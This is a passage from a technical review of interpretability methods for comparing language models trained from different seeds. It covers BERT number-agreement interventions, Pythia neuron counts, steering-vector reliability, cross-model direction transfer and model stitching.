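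These experiments don't show that the relation between seeds has to be nonlinear. Ren and colleagues did not test a Procrustes rotation, and their linear regression looks too weak. Its distance on the MNLI training sentences was 0.100, while a form of canonical correlation analysis, which is also linear, reached 0.055. Least squares should have the smallest training error of any linear map, so either the regression didn't reach its optimum or the two distances are on different scales. BERT's lack of rotation symmetry means that fewer BERTs are exactly equivalent to one another, but it gives no reason to expect a nonlinear map between them.

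The seeds also differed more in the later layers. Distances after alignment were near 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose to more than 0.06 by layer 12, or 0.12 after fine-tuning.

If the true map $g$ were nonlinear, a direction $v$ would have no single counterpart in the other seed. A small step along $v$ from the activation $h$ would become a step along $J_g(h)\,v$, where $J_g(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $h$, and this matrix changes from one input to the next. If $g$ is a rotation, the matrix is the same everywhere, so $v$ has the same counterpart for every input.

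## Finding the direction afresh in each seed and comparing its effect

A direction has different coordinates in each run, but its effect on the output doesn't depend on them. The simplest way to compare seeds is therefore to refit the direction in each seed by the same procedure and compare the effects.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a direction for subject number (singular or plural) controls verb agreement in ten seeds. The steps are:

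1. Choose the prompts, the token position and the fitting method before looking at any effects.
2. In each seed, collect activations and fit a direction at every layer.
3. Give every direction the same orientation, say from singular to plural.
4. Intervene on a separate set of prompts and measure how much the output changes.
5. Repeat step 4 with random directions, to see how much any change of that size does.

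The fitting method has to treat all axes of the residual stream alike. The difference of means does, because rotating every activation rotates the difference in the same way. So do ridge regression and logistic regression with a squared penalty, because rotation doesn't change the length of the weight vector. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours directions close to the axes, so it could produce directions that don't match in two runs that compute exactly the same function.

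The researcher can then compare five quantities that a rotation leaves alone:

- Effect size: for example, the change in the log-odds of "are" against "is".
- Sign: whether a push towards plural makes the plural verb more likely.
- Best layer: where the intervention has the largest effect.
- Number of dimensions: how many directions it takes to get a fixed share of the effect.
- Dose: the smallest strength that reverses the model's answer.

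The choice of layer and dose can distort the comparison between seeds. Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used to measure its effect overstates the effect. Using a layer chosen in one seed can make another seed seem to have no effect when its best layer is only slightly different. Two runs can also differ in the overall size of their activations, so adding $5v$ may be a much larger change, relative to the activations, in one run than in the other. Removing or reflecting the activation's component along $v$ avoids this problem because the change is proportional to that component.

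### Reversing subject number in BERT

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) tests whether BERT uses a linear encoding of number to choose between "is" and "are". The test sentences have a relative clause between the subject and a masked verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". BERT's answer is correct if it gives the higher probability to the form that agrees with the subject.

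They collected activations at the subject's position and used INLP to find $k$ orthogonal unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that separate singular from plural subjects. The intervention is

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j^\top h)\, b_j .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this removes the coordinates in the number subspace, with $\alpha = 2$ it reverses their signs, and with $\alpha = 5$ it multiplies them by −4. Hao and Linzen tried values of 2, 4 and 8 for $k$ and 2, 3 and 5 for $\alpha$. The largest values of both had the greatest effect.

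Intervening on all positions at layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the correct verb from 91.7% to 15.4%. If the intervention only destroyed the information about the subject's grammatical number, BERT would have to guess and accuracy would be near 50%. If it gave the subject the opposite grammatical number, accuracy would fall towards 0.

Intervening only at the subject's position in layer 8 had a much weaker effect, leaving accuracy at 57.5%. Some sentences contain a second cue to the subject's number, such as the verb "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers is happy". In sentences without such a cue, intervening at the subject's position alone brought accuracy close to 0 in layers 0 to 6. In sentences with one, even intervening at both the subject and the embedded verb had no effect, which suggests that BERT spreads the information over additional positions.

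In layers 10 to 12, the subspace fitted at the subject's position had no effect, but a new subspace fitted at the masked verb's position reduced accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12. If the number information moves to the verb a layer or two earlier in another seed, a test at one fixed layer and position could wrongly suggest that the direction has no effect in that seed.

The formula also assumes that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. If singular subjects had coordinate 3 and plural subjects 1, multiplying by −4 would give −12 and −4. Both would then be on the plural side, so only the answers for singular sentences would change, and accuracy would be about 50% with equal numbers of each. BERT's accuracy was 15%, so most answers of both kinds changed, but in another seed the classes might be less well centred around zero. Reflecting the coordinates about the midpoint between the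 classes would remove this source of variation.

To test for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the intervention to number-neutral words (all words except nouns and verbs). This did not change perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts words. Intervening along a random 8-dimensional subspace multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average.

This is good evidence that the number intervention is selective, but the contrast with random subspaces may be partly due to the size of the change. A random 8-dimensional subspace contains on average 8/768 of an activation's squared length, or about 10% of its length. Multiplying that component by $\alpha = 5$ gives a shift of about half the activation's length. If number coordinates are near zero for words like "the", the number intervention moves those activations much less.

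An earlier study of the same sentences, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used ten random subspaces as a control in several sizes of BERT. The random subspaces had a stronger effect on the smaller models than on BERT-base, so each model needs its own random control.

### The repeat on the MultiBERTs

Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on the 25 MultiBERTs and got similar results. They presumably fitted a new subspace in each model, because one copied from another run would have acted much like a random one. The similar results are good evidence that BERT's training procedure reliably produces a number subspace that controls the verb.

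It shows much less about how the effect varies between seeds. Neither the text nor the figure's caption gives a result for any individual seed, or a range across seeds. If the 25 models averaged 15% correct, for example, they might all be near 15%, or the intervention might have reduced accuracy to 0% in 21 of them and left it at 94% in the other four.

The error bands are 95% confidence intervals from five samples of 4,000 activations each, used to train the INLP probes. They measure how much the result depends on the probe's training data, so they can be narrow even if the seeds differ greatly.

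Hao and Linzen point out that a failed intervention can't rule out a linear encoding, because INLP may have missed it. A failure in one seed therefore wouldn't show that the seed lacks such an encoding.

### Refitted interventions in the Pythia seeds

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) report results on subject-verb agreement for each of ten seeds of Pythia-410M, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". They intervened on MLP neurons at the subject's position. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction, so the number of neurons needed is also the number of directions.

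Their measure is the agreement gap $G$, the average log-ratio between the probabilities of two verb forms, such as "is" and "are". Let $G_b$ be the gap on the original sentence and $G_s$ the gap for the same two verbs when the subject has the opposite number. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages gives $G_{\text{avg}}$, and copying them from the other sentence gives $G_{\text{swap}}$. Then

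$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}.$$

Both measures divide by the model's own gap, so a seed with stronger verb preferences doesn't automatically get a larger score. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons with a gradient-based score and counted how many of the top ones it took for both measures to reach 50%. For seven of the ten seeds, the counts were:

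| Seed | Step 2,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 1 | 462 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 345 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 5 | 477 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 6 | 569 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 7 | 473 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 8 | 467 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

In all seven, the count falls during training from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen or fewer, but the final counts differ by a factor of eight. Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, but this can't explain the whole difference. A count of 48 means that 32 neurons were too few, and a count of 6 means that 8 were enough, so the true counts differ at least fourfold.

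Some of the variation between seeds may be temporary. Seed 2 needed 23 neurons at step 50,000 and 48 at the end, while seed 5 was far behind the others at step 18,000 and then mostly caught up. In seeds 3 and 4, the two with known training failures, the counts jumped at the same steps where training loss spiked.

Yao and colleagues used gradients only to rank neurons and then measured the neurons' effects directly. Gradient estimates of effects can be inaccurate. In five seeds of the bracket-tracking model, McCann compared a gradient estimate of each component's effect with the measured effect, and the correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. A study that used only the estimates could report that an effect had changed sign between seeds when the estimate was wrong.

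Finding an effect in every seed means little if the search would succeed on any model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with Kristi giving something to someone. The model should answer "Juana". The hypothesised intermediate variable is the order of the names. They searched for it in Pythia models with both ordinary DAS and a version that replaces the rotation with an invertible neural network.

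The neural network reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models, which can't do the task. On Pythia-410M, the rotation came close to 100% only at the end of training. Comparing seeds with the neural network could therefore show the variable in all of them, regardless of what each had learned.

The effects of gender directions are harder to compare because the seeds themselves differ in behaviour, as the Winogender scores showed. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores for professions correlate only weakly between BERT pretraining seeds, although all the correlations are above 0.40.

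One solution is to compare each seed with itself before and after the intervention. Sellam and colleagues did this for an intervention on training data, training each MultiBERT for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Afterwards the Winogender bias scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the original range, but the score fell in most seeds, by 0.162 on average. The same comparison would work for an intervention on a direction.

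### Separating the seed from the measurement

Two refits can differ because the models differ, because the prompts differ, or because the probe or DAS started from a different random guess. To separate these, the researcher needs several prompt samples per training seed and several initialisations per prompt sample. We can then write the measured effect for seed $s$, prompt sample $p$ and initialisation $i$ as

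$$y_{spi} = \mu + a_s + b_{sp} + c_{spi},$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect and the other terms are independent deviations. The total variance is the nested sum

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{init}} .$$

A study with one fit per seed sees only the total. If each seed has $P$ prompt samples with $I$ initialisations each, the variance of a seed's average is

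$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_s) = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{init}}}{PI}.$$

The following numbers are invented. They show how much an intervention reduces accuracy, in percentage points, with two prompt samples per seed and two initialisations per sample.

| Training seed | Prompt sample 1 | Prompt sample 2 | Seed average |
|---|---|---|---|
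| A | 70, 74 | 60, 64 | 67 |
| B | 68, 72 | 78, 82 | 75 |
| C | 62, 66 | 52, 56 | 59 |

Each pair of initialisations differs by 4 points, so the estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{init}}$ is $4^2/2 = 8$. The two prompt-sample averages within each seed differ by 10 points, which gives a variance of 50. Initialisation contributes $8/2 = 4$ of this, leaving 46 for the prompts. The seed averages have a variance of 64. Prompts and initialisation together contribute $50/2 = 25$, leaving 39 for the training seed.

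The total variance is 93, of which the training seed accounts for 42%. With one fit per seed, the results would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, and a researcher might attribute all of it to training. The estimated standard deviation from the seed alone is 6.2 points, and even that estimate would be very uncertain with only three seeds.

Using the same prompt samples for every seed cancels part of the prompt variance in comparisons between seeds, because a sample that gives weak effects in every model lowers all the results together. The remaining prompt variance comes from seeds responding differently to the same prompts.

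We can do a similar calculation for real models with the two Winogender spreads from the Background, 0.11 across pretraining seeds and 0.05 for averages of five classifiers drawn from the whole pool. The variance of a single classifier's score is therefore about $5 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0125$, which is the sum of the seed variance $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ and the classifier-training variance. The variance of the seed averages, $0.11^2 = 0.0121$, equals $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ plus a fifth of the classifier-training variance. Solving the two equations gives 0.0120 for the pretraining seed and 0.0005 for classifier training. Because the published figures are rounded, the seed's share could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly all of the variance.

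The variation due to DAS's initialisation can be tiny. Yao and colleagues ran DAS from three initialisations to find a one-dimensional subspace in the output of one attention head in Pythia-1B. Its sufficiency was 71.49% (standard error 0.02) and its necessity was 70.90% (standard error 0.03).

Other experiments are less stable. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting interventions that produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. Each of its three seeds changes the prompt split, the planted directions and the DAS initialisation together, so their separate contributions to the spread between seeds, typically a few hundredths or more, can't be determined. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different GPU changed several detection scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fixing the initialisation seed does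 not remove this kind of variation.

### Steering vectors within a single model

Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the effects can vary a lot even when the weights stay the same. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted difference-of-means vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors worked on average, but their effects varied from one input to the next and were unreliable for many behaviours.

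Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions across training examples, and when the vector separated the two classes well. Researchers can compute both measures in every seed, which would help to explain a weak effect in any one seed.

The sign of an effect can vary between inputs too. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Suppose a vector moves 55 of 100 test inputs by +1 and the other 45 by −1. The average effect is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10. If the true average is 0.10, about one in six repeats with new test inputs would give a negative average. Opposite signs in two seeds would therefore be weak evidence that the models differ.

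Learning a steering direction by gradient descent adds variation, because the result depends on the starting point. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) describes such a method for honesty. The method's scores have a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points across random seeds. For comparison, exploratory runs scored 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B and 25.7 on Qwen3-14B. Answers to some questions moved more easily towards honesty and others towards dishonesty, but only 8% of questions had the same tendency across seeds.

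The vectors can vary more than their effects. Braun compared seven types of training prompt and found that they gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, although the vectors performed about equally well overall. A low cosine between directions from two training seeds, even after a Procrustes rotation, could therefore come from the prompts. Refitting the direction on new prompts within each seed and taking its cosine with the original shows how much agreement to expect when the training seed stays the same.

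## Carrying a direction from one run to another with a fitted map

Refitting can show that each of ten seeds has a direction that controls verb agreement, but not that the ten directions correspond, because every fit starts afresh from labelled prompts. To test correspondence, a researcher finds the direction in one seed, translates it into another seed's coordinates with a map fitted without labels for the concept, and measures its effect there.

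### The procedure

Call the seed that supplies the direction A and the seed that receives it B.

1. Run both models on the same neutral text and record their activations at the same layer and token positions.
2. Fit a map from A's activations to B's on most of the text, and check it on the rest.
3. Find a direction $v_A$ in A with labelled prompts.
4. Apply the map to $v_A$ and rescale the result to the length chosen for the intervention.
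5. Intervene in B on new prompts and measure the change in behaviour.
6. Repeat step 5 with B's own refitted direction and with random directions of the same length.

The text in step 1 should be neutral because a map fitted on labelled examples of the concept could learn to send A's class difference to B's, which would almost guarantee that the direction transfers. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and used another 3,200 to choose the ridge penalty.

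The usual maps, in order of increasing freedom, are

$$h_B \approx R\,h_A, \qquad h_B \approx \alpha R\,h_A, \qquad h_B \approx M h_A + b,$$

where the first two assume that both models' activations have mean zero. $R$ is the Procrustes rotation. The best scale $\alpha$ is the sum of the singular values of $X_B^\top X_A$ divided by $\lVert X_A\rVert_F^2$. Ridge regression gives $M$ and $b$. At Pythia-70m's width of 512, the affine map has 262,656 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation, so it needs more text.

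When A's activations vary little along a direction, a rotation preserves the direction's length, but the text barely constrains where the rotation sends it. Ridge regression shrinks such a direction, multiplying its length by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \lambda/n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along it. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its length and one of variance 0.01 keeps half. If $v_A$ combines the two, the mapped vector points too far towards the high-variance part, and rescaling it in step 4 doesn't correct this.

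The offset $b$ should not be part of the mapped direction. A direction is a difference between activations, and the offset cancels:

$$(M h_1 + b) - (M h_0 + b) = M(h_1 - h_0).$$

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead defines the mapped steering vector as $Av + p$, where $p$ is the offset. The paper uses small models to steer larger ones from the same family. Suppose $A$ leaves every vector unchanged and $p = (0, 3)$. Then the direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 3), and its opposite, (−1, 0), becomes (−1, 3). The cosine between the results is 0.8, so steering towards the concept and away from it would push the model in similar directions. The problem is minor only when $p$ is much shorter than $Av$.

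Probes need a different rule because a probe reads activations and is not a displacement of them. If $M'$ and $b'$ map B's activations back to A's, then

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top(M' h_B + b') = (M'^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant},$$

so the probe's weights in B are $M'^\top w$. Suppose B's first coordinate is twice A's and the second is the same. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe that adds A's two coordinates becomes (0.5, 1). A rotation gives the same vector under both rules, so the distinction matters only for less constrained maps. It can matter a lot there. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into a Gemma model with the rule for displacements, the probes kept at most 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe. With the correct rule they kept at least 86%.

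### Normalised transfer

To compare results between seeds, we need to allow for how strongly B responds to its own direction and how strongly it responds to any push of that size. Normalised transfer does both:

$$T = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{random}}},$$

where $E$ is the measured effect in B. Suppose B's own number direction raises the probability of a plural verb by 0.60, the carried direction raises it by 0.45, and random directions raise it by 0.02 on average. Then

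$$T = \frac{0.45 - 0.02}{0.60 - 0.02} = \frac{0.43}{0.58} \approx 0.74.$$

A value of 1 means the carried direction works as well as B's own, and 0 means it works no better than a random one. $T$ can exceed 1 because the refitted direction isn't necessarily the best one in B. If $E$ is signed, a clearly negative $T$ means the carried direction changes the concept the wrong way.

In this example, subtracting the random effect hardly matters, since the plain ratio is 0.75. It matters more for measures that can't be negative, such as the total change in the output distribution, because the effects of random pushes don't average out to zero. If the random effect were 0.30, the plain ratio would still be 0.75, but $T$ would be 0.50.

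$T$ is unreliable when B's own direction has little effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a comparison by Agarwal, over all 20 ordered pairs of five models, of how often steering had an effect. The rate was 71.0% for translated directions, 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The models' own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, which is too little for a meaningful ratio of translated to own. That ratio is 1.04 on the raw rates, which would suggest perfect transfer, and 5.3/2.3, or about 2.3, after subtracting the baseline from both. A study should therefore report $E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{random}}$ alongside $T$.

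Random directions are also a lenient control. A ridge map tends to turn any vector towards the directions in which B's activations vary most, and pushing along those may have side effects that a random push lacks. Carrying a vector for an unrelated concept through the same map would reveal this. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar check, counting a direction as specific only if a random direction, an orthogonal one and one from the wrong layer or source each achieve less than half of its effect.

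### McCann's steering tests

McCann carried difference-of-means vectors between seeds in both the small bracket model and Pythia-70m, without applying a map. At each position, the bracket model outputs the current token, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. For this test, McCann trained seed 0 normally, then copied its trained input and output matrices into seeds 1 to 4 and froze them, so only the layers in between could differ.

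The vectors came from seed 0, at a point inside the second layer, and their effects in the other seeds varied:

- A vector that shifts the reported depth worked as well in the other seeds as in seed 0, with an effect ratio of 1.02 at strength 2.
- A vector that suppresses the "invalid" output needed about four times the dose.
- A vector that amplifies the signal for closing brackets failed. At strength 0.5 it had no effect in seed 0, but it lowered accuracy by 18.3 percentage points in the other seeds. At strength 1, the effect elsewhere was 8.43 times as large as in seed 0.

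McCann's explanation is that the shared output matrix reads depth along the same directions in every seed, which ties that part of the residual stream to common coordinates. The closing-bracket signal matters mainly to the inner layers, which could use different coordinates in each run. The fitted rotations are consistent with this, since they were somewhat closer to the identity in these seeds (distances of 9.4 to 10.7) than in the independently initialised ones. But the evidence comes from only three vectors in one small model, and McCann sorted them into categories after seeing how they behaved.

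The Pythia seeds share no weights. McCann used 20 sentences per class to build vectors for sentiment, a preference between names, and number size at layer 3 of seed 1. McCann then applied the vectors to other seeds without rotating them. All of them failed at every strength, and the ratio of the effect in the target seed to the effect in seed 1 ranged from 1.8 to 10. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and says in the discussion that the sign is inverted.

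The ratio doesn't show that the vector's effect on sentiment reversed. It compares how far the vector moved each model's output distribution, measured as a KL divergence, which can't be negative. A ratio of 10 means that the target's predictions changed ten times as much as the source's by this measure, but they could have changed towards positive sentiment, towards negative sentiment or in some unrelated way. Suppose the vector raises the log-odds of "great" against "awful" by 1 in seed 1, with a divergence of 0.1. If it leaves those log-odds unchanged in seed 2 but makes the model predict commas everywhere, the divergence might be 0.5. The ratio would then be 5, even though the effect on sentiment hasn't reversed.

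If the seeds' coordinates are as unrelated as McCann's rotation audit suggests, an unrotated vector is effectively a random direction in the target. A small push along it should be as likely to raise positive sentiment as to lower it, with no effect on average. Consistent reversal in many seeds would therefore be surprising, because it would require some relation between their coordinates.

The large ratios are hard to explain without a random control. Seed 1's own vector probably lies along directions in which its activations normally vary, while a vector from another seed pushes the target into states it rarely produces. Hao and Linzen's random subspaces disrupted BERT similarly. The target seeds might also be more sensitive to any change in their activations. Testing random vectors of equal length in both the source and the target would distinguish between the two explanations.

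### Whether rotated vectors transfer between seeds

The more important gap is that McCann reports no steering test with a rotated vector in either model. McCann states in the abstract that a single Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between independently trained models, and later lists the matching prediction as "confirmed qualitatively" on Pythia-70m. The evidence given there is that *unrotated* vectors failed. They would fail whether or not a rotation could fix them, so their failure doesn't confirm the prediction. McCann did test the rotation on sparse autoencoders, but reconstructing activations well doesn't guarantee that a steering vector keeps its effect.

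The missing experiment would take little work, because McCann had already fitted the rotations. For sentiment, it would measure the log-odds of positive against negative words in each of the other eight seeds while pushing activations along four kinds of vector: the seed's own vector, the rotated vector, the unrotated vector and a set of random ones. This would give a value of $T$ for each seed.

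Rotated directions do work between some models that differ in more than their training seed. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translates steering vectors from another model into an instruction-tuned Llama model. Procrustes rotation was the best translation method tested at every layer, and the vectors it produced scored an average of 5.6 points below Llama's own on the study's faithfulness score.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests this more broadly, on 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction at a given layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation from one model to the other on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the directions for 300 unrelated words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor", so they compared how the carried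 directions and the receiving model's own directions affected 2,499 other words. The rank correlation was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers. With the best linear map it was 0.85 and 0.78, and with a rotation fitted on mismatched words it was zero or slightly negative.

The rotation recovers about 92% of what the linear map achieves. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from differences in scale between axes, since a rotation combined with rescaling by each model's own covariance reached 0.84 and 0.77. Rank correlation doesn't measure strength, so a carried direction could have a high correlation while producing the right pattern of side effects at a fraction of the size.

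Sadeghi and Becker measured how strongly carried directions steer, using affine maps between three instruction-tuned models. They compared mean-difference directions carried from another model with the target model's own, at an equal side effect on neutral text. The carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about the concept. They used a rotation only to carry probes, not to steer.

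Their results also show why comparing vectors can't replace the intervention. In the two sentiment tests with Gemma as the target, the cosine between the carried direction and Gemma's own was −0.17 and −0.02, but both carried directions steered sentiment the right way, at 72% and 70% of the strength of Gemma's own. Gemma's mean difference separates positive from negative reviews poorly, so most of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. The carried vector can lack that part without losing much of the effect.

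Two seeds of one model share an architecture, tokenizer and training text, so mapping between them should be easier than mapping between model families. Rotated directions would therefore probably work between the Pythia seeds, but we can't infer from this how large $T$ would be or how much it would vary.

### Inserting a whole translated activation

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer partly completed reasoning from one model to another and got a clearly negative result. This is a more demanding task for the map than carrying a direction. They gave Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M the same passage and a question that requires several facts from it. They then translated the smaller model's activations at layer 8 with a linear map and inserted them at layer 16 of the larger model. The two models differ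 in size as well as weights, so this isn't a comparison between seeds.

The map looked excellent. On activations scaled to length 1, it explained 88% of the variance, and the cosine between translated and actual activations averaged 0.97. The larger model's answers on 396 questions showed no benefit:

| Input to Pythia-410M | Answers that contain the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| Normal run, nothing inserted | 8.8% |
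| Its own activations, reinserted by the same code | 8.8% |
| Text written by Pythia-160M, in place of the passage | 8.3% |
| Translated activations added at 1% strength | 9.3% |
| Partial replacement (30%) | 4.9% |
| Full replacement, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Full replacement, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |

Adding translated activations gave a small gain that is within the margin of error, but replacing the original activations with them removed almost all of the model's ability to answer. The result in the second row rules out a fault in the code that inserts the activations.

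Because the map learned to predict activations of length 1, its outputs had an average length of 0.85, while the larger model's own activations had a length of about 68.7. Rescaling the outputs raised the score only from 0.3% to 0.8%, so most of the damage came from errors in direction. Even at a cosine of 0.97, the sideways error is about 23% of the vector's length. For an activation of length 68.7, that is about 16, which could easily exceed the differences that distinguish one question from another.

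Translated activations from the wrong question did about as badly (0.5%). The difference from 0.8% is one or two answers, so Zhang and Xin can't show that the right question's activations carried any usable information. It would help to know the cosine for mismatched questions. If all activations share a large constant part, mismatched ones would also have a high cosine, and 0.97 would be weaker evidence that the map is accurate.

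The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than the damage. Passing the information as ordinary text didn't help the larger model either, so the smaller model may have had nothing useful to contribute. The larger model also answered fewer than one question in ten without help. But replacement removed answers the larger model could already give, and a good enough translation of an activation for the same prompt should have preserved at least some of them. The experiment covers only one layer, one task and one pair of models.

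### Mapping the change instead

The difference between replacing an activation and adding a carried direction is visible in the formulas:

$$h_B' = M h_A + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_B' = h_B + \alpha M v_A .$$

Replacing model B's activation with a mapped one puts the map's whole error into B. Adding a mapped direction keeps B's own activation, so the only error introduced is the error in the added vector. If the sideways error is 23% of the vector's length in both cases, replacing an activation of length 68.7 introduces an error of about 16, while adding a vector of length 5 introduces an error of about 1.1. Zhang and Xin's additive test doesn't count as carrying a direction, because they added a small multiple of a whole activation.

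In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) mapped changes within a single model, Gemma4-12B. The model added or subtracted numbers given as text or as an image. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace for the answer at layer 43. They then tested whether the subspace from one combination controls the answer in another.

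They scored the results with the same formula as $T$, using random subspaces of equal dimension as the baseline. They drew these subspaces from the main directions of the target condition's activations, which makes them a stricter control than arbitrary subspaces. Dividing by the target's own effect was necessary because even the native subspaces worked less often for images (69–75% of swaps) than for text (83–86%).

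To carry a change, they took the difference between two activations in the source condition, such as the change from 52 to 71, and expressed it in the coordinates of the source subspace. They rotated it into the coordinates of the target subspace and added it to the target's activation. Averaged over the four transfers between text and images with the same operation, the recovery was:

| Method | Normalised transfer |
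|---|---|
| Reuse the source subspace directly | 0.532 |
| Carry the change with a random rotation | 0.002 |
| Carry the change with a scale but no rotation | 0.006 |
| Carry the change with a fitted rotation | 0.718 |
| Carry the change with a fitted rotation and scale | 0.914 |
| Carry the change with any linear map | 0.963 |

Unlike the other methods, direct reuse has no rotation and swaps coordinates between two activations from the *target* condition, so only the choice of subspace comes from the source. The fitted rotation did better even though the change it applied came from the source. All four conditions use the same residual stream, which helps direct reuse here. Between independently trained runs, it wouldn't have that advantage and should score close to 0.

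Mapping a change in activation, rather than a whole activation, cancels any constant difference between the two conditions. Suppose that, along one coordinate, text activations for the numbers 52 and 71 are 5.2 and 7.1, while image activations are 15.2 and 17.1. Copying the text value 7.1 into the image run would give an activation far outside the normal range. Adding the text change of 1.9 to 15.2 gives 17.1, the correct image value for 71. An affine map could learn the difference of 10 and translate whole activations, but it would also have to predict the rest of the activation correctly.

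This argument concerns what the researcher inserts. The data used to fit the rotation mattered much less. When Juan and colleagues fitted the rotation on whole activations, it recovered about 0.71 on average, compared with 0.718 when they fitted it on changes. They didn't test replacing the whole activation, so the case for inserting only the change rests mainly on the algebra. The contrast with Zhang and Xin's result is consistent with this argument, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question.

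Adding the scale improved the results as much as adding the rotation had improved on direct reuse. The fitted scale was about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 in the other direction. With a perfect fit, the product of the two scales would be 1, but it is about 0.83 because least squares shortens the output of an imperfect map. The square root of their ratio cancels this shortening and suggests that changes in the image condition are about 0.71 times as long as in text. A fitted $\alpha$ therefore makes the intervention slightly too weak in both directions. Between seeds, a researcher can avoid this by using the fitted map only for the direction and setting the strength separately, at an equal length relative to B's activations or at an equal side effect.

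Juan and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the map needs. They ordered pairs of matched directions by how strongly the changes in the two conditions vary together, and carried only the first few. The geometric match levelled off early, but the map needed 16 to 19 of its 22 dimensions to reach 95% of its full effect on answers. A map chosen for overall similarity can therefore miss directions that the behaviour depends on, which is a reason to train the map on behaviour directly.

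## Learning a causal subspace that two runs share

Zhang and Xin found that their translated activations did not help the larger Pythia model, and concluded that useful transfer probably requires training the map on how the receiving model responds to the mapped activations. The methods in this section do this by freezing both models' weights, inserting a mapped activation into one model, and adjusting the map until that model's output is right.

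### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak later used it to compare networks trained from different seeds. It joins the first layers of a source model A to the last layers of a target model B through a small trainable map $T$, called the stitch. A computes its activation $h_A$, the stitch turns it into $T(h_A)$, and B finishes the computation. Training minimises

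$$\mathcal L(T) = \mathbb E_x\big[\ell\big(f_B(x,\,T(h_A)),\; y\big)\big],$$

where $f_B$ is the rest of B, $\ell$ is a measure of error such as cross-entropy, and $y$ is either the correct answer or A's own output. If the stitched model does about as well as B alone, researchers often conclude that A and B represent similar information at that layer.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, the stitch can read parts of $h_A$ that don't affect A's output. Suppose A's choice between "is" and "are" depends only on the first coordinate of $h_A$, and the second coordinate holds a copy of the subject's number that no later layer reads. A stitch that copies the second coordinate into B's number direction works perfectly, but it matches an inert direction in A with a causally active one in B.

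Second, the stitch replaces B's whole activation, so it needs only one working activation per outcome. B may produce thousands of different activations before "is", but a stitch that maps every singular sentence to the same one scores as well as one that translates each activation faithfully.

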